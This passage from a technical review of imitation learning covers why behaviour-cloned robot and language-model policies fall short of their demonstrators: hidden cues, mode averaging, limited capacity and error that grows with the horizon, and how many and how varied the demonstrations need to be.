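which is 0.69 when the two values are equally common. Under squared error, a policy that outputs a single action learns the mean, $p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$, and an error of $p(1-p)(a_1-a_0)^2$ remains. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) makes the same point about agreement: the ambiguity of the observations sets the ceiling, whatever the student's architecture or training.

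Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition under which a cue hidden from the student does not impair imitation. Given what the student observes, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher observes. A driver may hear the radio, for instance, but steer the same way whatever is playing.

Averaging can also be harmless when the cue does change the action. Suppose an operator squeezes light boxes with 8 newtons and heavy ones with 12, and the policy, which cannot tell them apart, learns to use 10. If the heavy boxes need at least 9 newtons and the light ones can withstand 15, the policy will hold both safely. If the light ones collapse at 9, it will crush them all. The squared error is 4 in both cases, so the loss does not indicate whether the average is safe.

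The choice of loss also affects safety. Suppose a driver passes a pillar on the left or the right depending on where they mean to go next, which the policy doesn't know. A policy trained with squared error averages the two steering angles and drives into the pillar, while one trained with log loss picks one of the two sides, both of which are clear.

But log loss does not help if only one of the actions is safe. Suppose the driver brakes for a siren in 1 per cent of the recorded moments, and the car has no microphone. The policy learns to brake 1 per cent of the time, whether or not a siren is sounding. The unavoidable loss is only 0.056, and a policy that never brakes agrees with the driver 99 per cent of the time. Yet both policies nearly always fail to brake for a siren. A cue that is rare in the data can have little effect on the loss and still matter more than any other when the car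 is driven.

Sampling can also fail when several actions have to agree with each other. *PAST* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives an extreme example in which the task is to write $T$ identical binary digits. The teacher has a hidden digit and always writes that one. The student begins by writing random digits, and the teacher labels these attempts. The earlier digits in an attempt are unrelated to the hidden one, so the student's best prediction at every position is an even chance of 0 or 1. Training therefore changes nothing, and with ten digits the student succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The student could have succeeded without the hidden digit by repeating its own first digit, and it would have learned to do so from the teacher's own answers, in which every digit matches the one before.

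### How much a missing sense costs

The cleanest experiments train the same kind of policy with and without one input. *Glovity* (2025) did this with force and torque readings for a robot that turns the pages of a book. *FILIC* (2025) added an estimate of the force at the end of the arm. Xu and colleagues had no force sensor, but gave their policy the recent commands. These can stand in for a force reading in slow, firm contact, where the difference between the commanded and actual positions closely tracks the force.

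| Task | Without the force cue | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a page (*Glovity*) | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Simulated contact task (*FILIC*) | 68% | 90% |
| Inserting a plug, socket visible (Xu and colleagues) | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Inserting a plug, socket hidden (Xu and colleagues) | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The plug results are the most informative, because the force cue doubled the success rate when the plug hid the socket from the camera but added nothing when the camera could see the socket. The page-turning result is weaker evidence, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. In *FILIC*'s four tasks on a real robot, estimated force raised success by 33 to 53 percentage points.

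An extra input can improve a policy on some tasks and make it worse on others. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) ran 45 rollouts for each combination of task and input type, and adding force readings improved performance on most of its four tasks. With force readings, a policy that missed a drawer handle could detect the lack of resistance, go back and try again. But in nut assembly, where force matters little, the policy without force readings did better.

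### When the episode reveals the cue

A policy with memory can sometimes infer, during an episode, a cue that only the demonstrator sees. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analysed cues that stay fixed throughout an episode. They proved that a learner trained on its own rollouts can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance if the history reveals the cue and early mistakes are recoverable. Behaviour cloning has no such guarantee, even with the same memory.

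Their simplest test has five levers, one of which is correct. The demonstrator knows which, but the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. A cloned policy in effect estimates the correct lever $c$ from the history of pulls $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$ as

$$p(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c)\prod_i \pi^*(a_i \mid c)\,P(f_i \mid a_i, c)$$

The factor $\pi^*(a_i \mid c)$ counts each past pull as evidence about the correct lever. This is right for the recordings, where an informed demonstrator chose the levers, but wrong in a rollout, because the policy chose them itself.

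Suppose the demonstrator is right 90 per cent of the time and the feedback is right 80 per cent of the time. The policy pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20 to about 6 per cent. With the extra factor, it rises to 69 per cent, so the policy will probably pull the same lever again, which raises the probability further. In the settings where cloning failed, Swamy and colleagues found that the policy kept repeating its first choice and was right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 pulls.

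They saw a similar effect in simulated running, where the demonstrator knew the target speed and the learner knew only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving the cloned policy the last five steps made it worse. Policies trained with DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, did not get worse in the same way. These results came from only four training runs per method, but Xu and colleagues found that memory both helped and hurt on real arms. When they lengthened the policy's history from one reading to nine, success at sorting identical-looking objects of 50 and 350 grams rose from 18 of 30 to 48 of 49, because the arm lags further behind its commands when it lifts a heavy object. The same change cut success at inserting the visible plug from 19 to 12 of 20. They suspect that the policy followed the trend of its past motion instead of the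 current image.

Memory can't help a learner infer a cue that only the human has if the learner's observations contain no evidence of it. In the lever test, this happens when the feedback is wrong exactly half the time, because it then carries no information. The evidence can also come too late, as when a collision is the first sign a car gets of what an officer's gesture meant. Memory also doesn't help when the cue changes at every step and affects only that step, because the learner can't build up evidence about it over time.

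Sometimes the student could find the information the teacher acts on, but the demonstrations do not show how. In one of Mammadov and colleagues' simulated mazes, the teacher sees every neighbouring cell and never needs to turn around. The student sees only three cells ahead, so it has to turn and look, which a perfect copy of the teacher would never do.

### Giving the demonstrator less

The Stanford slides suggest either giving the learner more context or collecting demonstrations from someone who has the same information as the learner. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) went further in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* and gave the demonstrator less information than the learner. Their operators inserted shaped pegs into matching holes while watching a degraded camera image, but the policy trained on the clear images. The training shapes were a square and a star, and the team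 tested each shape 24 times.

| What the operator saw | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole's shape masked | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

An operator who cannot see the shape of the hole has to search for the fit, and a policy that copies the search can use it on new shapes. Searching also makes demonstrations longer, so that policy's advantage could have come from having more data. The team tested this in a maze game by giving the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations the same total number of recorded steps, and it still did poorly on new mazes. The operator's view should be degraded only moderately, because under severe noise the operators themselves succeeded only 58 per cent of the time.

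When the demonstrator is another program, its designers can train it to be easier to imitate. Mammadov and colleagues train the teacher to act only on features the student can also get from its own observations, and they report a much smaller imitation gap. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found that in simulated locomotion, a teacher trained with extra motor noise can be better to copy than one trained for the exact conditions of use, even if the second teacher performs better.

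### Facts the language model lacks

The Stanford slides illustrate missing knowledge with a recorded conversation. Someone asks a friend how they are, and the friend answers and asks about last weekend's basketball game. A model trained on many such conversations has no shared past with its user, but it can still learn that a question about a recent event is a likely reply, and so ask about a game that never took place.

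Developers can measure this averaging in language models because they can show the same model a problem with and without its solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, starting from partial answers that had gone wrong. The model recovered in 77 per cent of cases with the reference solution and in 37 per cent without it. It recovered in only 32 per cent with an unrelated solution, so the benefit came from the solution's content. The paper also proves that the best student trained to copy the version that sees the solution matches that version's average over the solutions it might have seen. Training on these cases can therefore make the student less certain without making it more capable.

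The same calculation applies to factual questions. Suppose people who know the answers write the training examples, and none of them writes "I don't know". When the model doesn't know an answer, the closest imitation spreads its probability over plausible answers and gives almost none to "I don't know", so the model guesses in the same confident style as the writers.

According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned examples with new facts more slowly than examples that matched what they already knew. Once a model had learned the new facts, it could make more false statements about facts it had known before. The averaging argument doesn't predict these errors, because it predicts guesses only where knowledge is missing.

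Later work suggests two explanations, which may both be true. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that models answer unfamiliar questions the way they learned to answer unfamiliar training examples, which would be a habit of guessing. It also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, where they can displace correct ones. A habit of guessing calls for demonstrations that admit ignorance on questions this particular model cannot answer, while displacement calls for practice on facts the model has already learned. The paper reports that a small number of these familiar examples late in training reduces the false statements.

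Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can therefore teach it to make up facts. Most of the evidence comes from short questions that models answer from memory. The effect may be weaker when the model can look up the answer, because the missing fact is then among its inputs.

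## When the model is too small or of the wrong form

Even if a robot has the right body and receives every cue the demonstrator uses, its network may be unable to represent what the demonstrator does. The network may have too few parameters (adjustable weights), or its output may have a form that cannot express the demonstrator's choices. For example, a network that outputs one steering angle for each image cannot represent a driver who sometimes goes left and sometimes right in response to the same image, however many parameters it has.

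### The average of two good actions

The driver who passed a pillar on either side had a destination that the policy could not see, but averaging causes the same crash when nothing is hidden. Suppose a robot has to drive round a post, and its operators have no preference between the two sides. In half the demonstrations it passes one metre to the left of the post's centre, at −1, and in the other half one metre to the right, at +1. If the policy outputs a single position $x$, its expected squared error is

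$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2 = x^2+1$$

The loss is lowest at $x=0$, the centre of the post, where it is 1. Passing safely on either side gives a loss of 2. Training therefore pulls the policy away from both actions that work, and more demonstrations in the same proportions do not change this. Researchers call a cluster of similar actions a mode, and they call this failure **mode averaging**.

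Small changes to the loss do not stop the policy from steering into the post when half the demonstrations pass one metre to its left and half one metre to its right. If the network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, the best fit has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A robot that samples its position from this curve, and hits the post whenever it comes within half a metre of the centre, would collide 38 per cent of the time. With absolute error, the average loss is 1 everywhere between −1 and +1, so training does not push the policy away from the post. An uneven split between the two sides helps more. Under absolute error, even a 51 to 49 split makes the majority's path the best fit, while under squared error more than 75 per cent of the demonstrations have to pass on the same side before the average clears the post.

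In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. A policy that outputs a single plan for each image never succeeded in any of them, or in a test where a real surgical robot could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another policy in the tissue test had learned only one of the two ways, and it succeeded 85 per cent of the time. The robot had to commit to one of the demonstrators' choices in this task, but it did not have to reproduce both.

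### How a policy can represent both choices

Diffusion policies, and the closely related flow policies, start from random noise and turn it into an action in steps. In the flow version, training draws noise $z$ and mixes it with a demonstrated action $a$:

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network takes the observation, the mixture and $t$ as input, and learns to predict $a - z$, the direction from the noise $z$ to the action $a$, by minimizing squared error. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

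For the post, the ideal prediction has an exact formula. When the half-finished action is at $x$ at time $t$, the best guess of where it should end is

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, t] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

At $t=0$ the guess is 0, the same useless average as before. But for $x=0.3$ the guess is 0.54 at $t=0.5$ and above 0.999 at $t=0.8$. Noise that starts right of zero ends at +1 and noise that starts left of it ends at −1, so the robot passes on each side half the time. Squared error still produces an average at every step, but only over the demonstrations that fit the current $x$, and by the end only those on one side fit.

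This works only if the network can switch sharply between the two sides. Suppose the final position is $L$ times the starting noise, clipped to the range −1 to +1. The robot hits the post in 38 per cent of rollouts with $L=1$ and in 4 per cent with $L=10$. Datres and colleagues prove more generally that the smoother the map from noise to actions, the fewer well-separated modes it can reach with appreciable probability. In their navigation tasks, policies with steep maps succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of rollouts and those with much flatter maps in 41 to 47 per cent, but the flatter maps came from the tasks with 16 routes, which were harder anyway.

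ACT, one of the policies in Cowling's trials, relies on a hidden code instead. During training, a second network compresses the demonstrated actions into the code, and the policy reads it. At run time there is no demonstrated action, so the policy uses a code that doesn't depend on one. A penalty of weight $\beta$ limits how much the code reveals about the action. To distinguish $K$ equally common choices without error, the code must carry at least $\ln K$ units of information, which is 0.69 for left and right. Datres and colleagues show that it can carry at most a constant divided by $\beta$. They conclude that ACT's default, $\beta=10$, is likely to produce policies with a single mode.

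### Trained diffusion policies seldom show several modes

A policy that can represent both choices may still learn only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this with Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They started the block half a turn from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. They trained ten diffusion policies, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. On average, 97.6 per cent of a policy's rollouts went the same way round, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way in 50 rollouts. The favoured direction varied between training runs, so the task itself did not favour either one.

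The formula for the post helps to explain this. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal prediction directly from the demonstrations, and it produced both directions about equally often. They then measured how much the prediction changes as the noisy action moves from one mode towards the other. The ideal prediction changed by 4.29 and the trained networks' by only 0.24, so the networks had learned an almost flat curve where they needed a steep one. When the team changed only how training pairs noise with actions, matching each action to nearby noise, the networks' figure rose to 1.93. In three simulated tasks with two modes, the share of rollouts that took the less common direction rose by a factor of 6 to 15. Since the network was the same, the policy class contained policies that use both directions, and ordinary training had failed to find them. Under the definitions used so far, this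 is optimisation error, not misspecification.

Other groups have reported similar results. Lazzati and colleagues found no significant evidence of multiple modes in the diffusion policies they trained. *IMLE Policy* (2025) reports that Diffusion Policy is biased towards one mode when it starts near an edge, and that flow matching averages the modes. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 actions from flow policies for each observation and executed the mean. Averaging actions that pass a post on opposite sides would cause a collision, but success fell only from 97 to 95 per cent on Push-T and from 80 to 76 per cent on Tool-Hang, which requires a precise insertion.

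In many benchmarks, a policy with a single output may lose little, because the demonstrations seldom contain a real choice. Datres and colleagues estimate that popular simulated datasets average between 1.0 and 1.2 modes per situation, compared with up to 2.3 for the tissue recordings. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because camera images vary so much that two demonstrators rarely act differently on nearly the same input, so a single-output policy can learn to go left after one image and right after a slightly different one. Even when the average is near 1, a few situations, such as the half-turned block, may still offer a real choice.

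### What else may explain their success

If diffusion and flow policies seldom use several modes, something else must explain their good results. Pan and colleagues compared flow with regression (a single output trained by squared error) on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both, unlike many earlier comparisons. Regression did about as well on most benchmarks, and flow was clearly better only on a few tasks that demand high precision.

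Pan and colleagues tested whether hidden choices in the data caused that remaining lead by recording new demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that each situation had exactly one action. Flow's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. They rightly conclude that several modes in the data cannot account for the whole difference. But the lead fell by more than half, so hidden choices may account for much of it, unless a flow policy's actions are easier to copy than a human's.

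Pan and colleagues' explanation combines noise during training with a second attempt at each action. They built a policy that makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9, and feeds the result back into the network to make a second guess. In training, the second guess starts from the demonstrated action with some noise added, so the network learns to correct an inexact action. This policy acts deterministically and cannot represent two modes, yet it matched flow. With only the noise or only the second guess, it did no better than regression. After a disturbance, the successful versions also stayed closer to what demonstrators did in neighbouring situations, but Pan and colleagues say they know of no mechanism that would explain why.

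*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) hypothesizes that a diffusion policy finds the training image most like the current one and replays the actions recorded with it. When the researchers showed a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced an action sequence from its training data. Replaying recorded actions would also keep the policy's actions close to the demonstrators'.

Another comparison supports the view that the form of the output matters less than people assumed. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) attached different outputs to the same vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. On 24 simulated humanoid tasks, regression succeeded in 53.8 per cent of rollouts and two flow versions in 52.8 and 48.9 per cent. A version that writes actions as discrete tokens, which can easily represent both left and right as possible actions, succeeded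 in 45.0 per cent.

A developer can check for mode averaging before replacing anything. If the policy's action at an ambiguous moment lies between two demonstrated actions, its output has the wrong form. The developer can then change the form of the output or have operators always pass an obstacle on the same side. Changing the demonstrations is easier, but the robot then has no alternative when that side is blocked.

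### How much the number of parameters matters

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post by the robotics company Generalist AI, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. The company reports that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, which it calls ossification. Models with 6 billion parameters kept benefiting from the data, and those with 7 billion did better still.

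The company reported this result itself, and it measured the error in predicting the next action on a task withheld from training. Cowling's trials showed that such errors predict success poorly across models, so the larger models may not control robots better despite their lower error. Generalist AI ran blind trials on real robots, but the ones it reports vary the amount of training data, not the size of the model. The smaller models' plateau also doesn't prove that they lacked capacity, since their training may have stalled at weights that further data hardly changed.

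Independent tests cover smaller ranges or change other things along with size. Pan and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on two hard simulated tasks, and every type of policy improved with size. Regression did relatively well in the smallest networks, while flow gained more from the larger ones, so a comparison of the two at one size may not hold at another. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested models on picking named objects from arbitrary positions. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not improve SmolVLA's performance. The larger $\pi_{0.5}$ did better, though it still rarely succeeded. The two models differ in many ways besides size, so the result is consistent with a shortage of capacity but does not establish one.

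*ScaleVLA* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. Yu, Liu and colleagues, all affiliated with the robot maker Galbot, took vision-language models with 2 to 552 billion parameters, kept their weights fixed, and trained the same action network on top of each.

| Test | 2 billion | 8 to 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard simulated suites | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| The same tasks with changed objects or scenes | 23–29% | 23–31% | 45% |
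| Inserting a real charger plug | 4 of 10 | not listed | 9 of 10 |

The plug result is suggestive at best, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The largest model also comes from a different family from the others, so its training and design could explain part of its lead. The experiment does not test capacity in the usual sense, because the part that learned from demonstrations was practically the same size throughout. The action network cannot recover anything the frozen model leaves out of its description of the scene. The gains suggest that larger pretrained models supply better descriptions, which addresses poor perception as much as a shortage of parameters.

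### Small students of strong teachers

Li and colleagues found a related effect in language models in 2025: small models learned less from a strong reasoner's long solutions than from simpler ones. The strong reasoner's solutions are better as solutions, so the problem must be a poor match between teacher and student.

One possible reason is the number of steps. Suppose a small model gets each step of a solution right 98 per cent of the time and cannot repair its mistakes. It will finish a 10-step solution correctly 82 per cent of the time, but a 100-step solution only 13 per cent of the time. A strong reasoner can complete long solutions because it makes fewer mistakes or notices them. A student that learns to write equally long solutions without becoming as reliable may do worse than one that learned a shorter method. This doesn't show that the student has too few parameters to do better,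 since training it differently might also make it more reliable.

### How a small misfit grows with the horizon

Rohatgi and colleagues treat a weaker language model copying a powerful one as a case of misspecification, and they analyse how log loss performs in such cases. When the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, their bound does not depend on the horizon $H$. Otherwise, the trained policy's squared distance from the demonstrator may be up to $C$ times that of the nearest policy in the class, and $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$.

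A small example shows how. At the start of each batch, an operator picks a tray for $H$ identical parts and puts every part in it. The operator picks the left tray for 99 batches in 100. The policy has no memory, so it can only put each part in the right tray with some fixed probability $p$, which can be as low as 1 in 100,000. At that setting it would fill the left tray almost without fail and miss only the rare right-hand batches. But its average log loss per part is

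$$-0.99\ln(1-p) - 0.01\ln p$$

which is 0.115 at the lowest setting and 0.056 at $p=0.01$, the minimum. Behaviour cloning therefore chooses 0.01. This is the correct frequency for a single part, and it scatters the parts of a long batch over both trays.

| Parts in a batch | Batches all on the left, $p=0.01$ | Squared distance, $p=0.01$ | Squared distance, $p=0.00001$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
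| 10 | 90% | 0.108 | 0.010 | 11 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.289 | 0.010 | 28 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.796 | 0.011 | 72 |
| 300 | 5% | 1.559 | 0.013 | 120 |

The ratio grows roughly in proportion to the length of the batch until the distance nears its maximum of 2. More recordings would not help, but a policy with a memory of where the last part went could copy the operator exactly.

The theorem puts a ceiling on this growth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, log-loss behaviour cloning on $n$ demonstrations satisfies

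$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\log W\,\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{H\log W}{\delta}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. $W$ is the largest ratio of the probability the demonstrator gives an action to the probability any policy in the class gives it, which is 100,000 in the example. If any policy in the class rules out an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes, $W$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A policy with $p=0$ would have infinite loss after a single right-hand batch, even though it matches the operator in 99 batches out of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues offer remedies for the dependence on $W$ and $\delta$, but the factor $H$ remains in all of them. One remedy suits a small model that copies a large one, because it uses the large model's probabilities.

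In principle, a learner can keep $C$ below a constant for any horizon. One way is to adapt the $\rho$-estimator, a statistical method that compares policies in pairs on whole rollouts and never lets one rollout count for more than 1. With batches of 300 parts, each left-hand batch counts 0.64 in favour of the policy with $p=0.00001$ and each right-hand batch counts 1 against it, so that policy wins easily. But the method has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival in the class, which is impractical for large networks.

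Practical methods add up a separate loss for each step, and a second theorem limits all of them. For every $H$, there is a text-generation problem and a class of policies with separate parameters for each step that together defeat any learner that chooses its policy one step at a time. For some demonstrator, the learner's expected squared distance is at least a constant times $H$ times the minimum, even with unlimited data. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this result, which is that the minimum in the proof is only $2^{-H}$. For 30 steps that is about one in a billion, and thirty times as much is still negligible. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a real robot or language model must perform noticeably worse.

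Methods that do not work step by step are also limited. For simple models that score each token by a weighted sum of fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee $C \le e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c > 0$. This bound grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so the result does not rule out a guarantee of, say, $\sqrt{H}$. They also give an algorithm for sequences made up of two symbols that learns in blocks of $K$ steps and reduces $C$ to about $H/K$. With 300 steps and blocks of 10, the factor would be about 30 instead of 300, apart from constants. The computation required rises steeply with block length.

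### The doubt about capacity

One participant in the 2019 exchange doubted that limited capacity would be a big issue. For single robot tasks, the participant was largely right about parameter count. A developer can usually train a larger network, and doing so brought moderate gains in most of the tests above. Only GEN-0 suggests a model size below which more data stops helping, and its evidence is prediction error.

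The doubt is less convincing when the problem is the form of the model's output. The participant suggested training with the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so a near miss gets only a small penalty. For the robot and the post, the basic version of this metric equals the absolute error, which is 1 whether the robot passes safely or drives into the post. The squared version is lowest when the robot drives into the post. A distance-based loss helps only where actions close to the demonstrator's are nearly as good.

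The doubt also assumes a fixed demonstrator, but in some proposals a model imitates ever more capable combinations of its own copies, which would eventually exceed any given capacity. And even a slight lack of capacity can cause a large problem. In the tray example, a policy without memory could have filled the left tray correctly in more than 99% of batches, but log loss selected one that does so in 5%.

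## When the demonstrations are too few or too uneven

Even a network that could copy the demonstrator exactly may learn something else, because many policies can fit the same recordings. Suppose a robot is trained on 50 recordings of the demonstrator picking up cups, and the handle points right in all of them. A policy that grips the handle wherever it is, as the demonstrator would, has the same loss on these recordings as a policy that always grips the right side of the cup. The difference appears only when the robot is given a cup with its handle on the left.

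### How many demonstrations are enough

More recordings rule out more of the wrong policies. If a demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and a policy would act differently at some point in 5 per cent of the demonstrator's runs, the chance that 100 recordings contain none of those runs is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the policy class contains a million such policies, about 5,900 of them will, on average, still fit all 100 recordings. It takes 328 recordings to bring that average down to 0.05.

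Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for log-loss behaviour cloning. If the class contains the demonstrator's policy and that policy is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the shortfall, $R$ is the largest total reward a rollout can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R=1$. With a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is about 140. Guaranteeing a success rate within 5 percentage points of the demonstrator's takes about 2,800 demonstrations, and guaranteeing one within 1 point takes about 14,000.

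These figures are no use for planning. A small network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the bound is 1.8 billion demonstrations, yet Cowling's ACT policies reached 88 per cent with 200. The bound does show how the need for data changes. Halving the shortfall doubles the number of demonstrations required, and that number does not depend on the horizon $H$.

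The missing $H$ is surprising, because errors can compound over a rollout. Older analyses count wrong decisions and assume each one can lose the whole reward, which makes the bound about $H$ times larger. Foster and colleagues count rollouts that contain at least one disagreement. Until the first disagreement, the policy and the demonstrator have taken the same actions and reached the same situations, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever one is in control. After that, the policy can lose at most $R$, however badly it acts.

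This independence from the horizon depends on three assumptions. The class must contain the demonstrator's policy, or the misfit can grow with $H$, as it did with the trays. The policy must use the same weights at every step, because with separate weights for each step $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. The total reward must also stay bounded as the task gets longer. If the robot can earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $H$. In simulated walking and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues lengthened the task while keeping the total reward on the same scale, and the shortfall did not grow.

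Human demonstrators are not deterministic, and this changes the rate. The main term becomes, up to a constant,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If the robot can earn reward at every step, the number needed may then grow with $H^2$. But $\sigma^2$ is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. An operator who succeeds in 39 of 40 attempts has a variance of only 0.024, however much the movements differ, so this term matters little for operators who nearly always succeed.

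### Why fifty recordings in one room are not fifty rooms

The bound assumes that the recordings cover the same range of situations as the rollouts. Fifty recordings from one kitchen give little information about other kitchens, and a thousand from the same kitchen may not give much more.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. People used hand-held grippers to record demonstrations of two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The team trained Diffusion Policy on different subsets of the demonstrations and tested each resulting policy 40 times, in places or with objects it hadn't been trained on. Testers awarded points for each stage of the task without knowing which policy was running, and the team rescaled the total to between 0 and 1.

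The gap between the score and 1 roughly followed a power law, $1-\text{score}=\beta X^{\alpha}$, where $X$ is the number of objects, environments, or object-environment pairs in the training data.

| What varied in training | Exponent α, pouring | Exponent α, mouse | Increase in X that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one environment | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.7 times for both tasks |
| Environments, with one object | −0.84 | −0.47 | 2.3 times (pouring), 4.4 times (mouse) |
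| Environment and object together | −0.58 | −0.68 | 3.3 times (pouring), 2.8 times (mouse) |

In these fits, the number of demonstrations grew along with the variety, so either could explain the gains. Lin and colleagues' raw scores allow a fairer comparison between policies trained on about 450 demonstrations each.

| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
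|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Scores stopped rising at about 400 demonstrations for 8 environment-object pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair. When the team recorded four objects in each of 16 environments, scores again levelled off at about 800, so the useful number of demonstrations seems to depend more on the number of environments than on the number of objects. To check the rule of 50 per environment, the team recorded that many in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, which took four people one afternoon. In new environments, the policies folded towels in 87.5 per cent of rollouts and unplugged chargers in 90 per cent. The team expects tasks that need more dexterity to require more than 50 demonstrations per environment.

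The exponents are uncertain. Each comes from six points, too few to tell whether the gap shrinks towards zero or levels off above it. For the mouse task, the fitted law predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 pairs, which Lin and colleagues did not test. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) repeated the object experiment with policies that receive a box marking the object to handle. It found similar exponents of −0.76 and −0.72, but with 95 per cent intervals of −0.99 to −0.53 and −0.96 to −0.48. Halving the gap could therefore take two to four times as many objects. The gains also tailed off, and a curve with a floor described this better than a power law. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding in this area, but notes that controlled studies are still rare.

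Variety also matters in large pretraining datasets. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained the same model separately on three subsets, each a tenth of a million-recording dataset, then adapted each version to the same four tasks. The average score was 0.33 with the subset that had few scenes and 0.36 with the subset that had only the most relevant tasks. It was 0.46 with a random tenth of every task, even though fewer of those recordings showed the skills the tests required (59 against 71 per cent).

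Adding pretraining data of the same variety helped slowly. Going from 100,000 recordings to a million raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58. The fitted exponent is −0.08, so halving the gap would take nearly 6,000 times as much data. That fit has only four points, and one is the model without pretraining, for which the team had to substitute the amount of fine-tuning data.

### When the task needs precision

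On an assembly line, the scene hardly changes, but small tolerances make the work difficult. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated arms to push a peg into a hole and varied the clearance. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, with an exponent of −0.72 at 10 millimetres and −0.19 at 4 millimetres. Halving the failure rate therefore took 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and would take about 38 times as many at 4 millimetres.

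They describe the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate by

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

where $P$ is the clearance, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants ($n$ is not the number of demonstrations here), and $c$ is the clearance at which the required number becomes infinite. For the basic system, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. Removing the wrist camera raised it to 3.85. More recordings could not make up for that loss near the limit.

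The limit is extrapolated from clearances of 4 millimetres or more, and each point came from a single training run, so the comparison between systems is more trustworthy than the exact values of $c$.

### What makes demonstrations uneven

Lin and colleagues advise their data collectors to agree on how to do a task and how long to take. Without this agreement, operators work at different speeds, choose different routes, hesitate, and make and then correct mistakes. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that crowd-sourced recordings from novices are inconsistent and that even a well-known collection of over 60,000 recordings contains poor ones. It proposes giving operators written feedback after each recording, while they can still change their habits.

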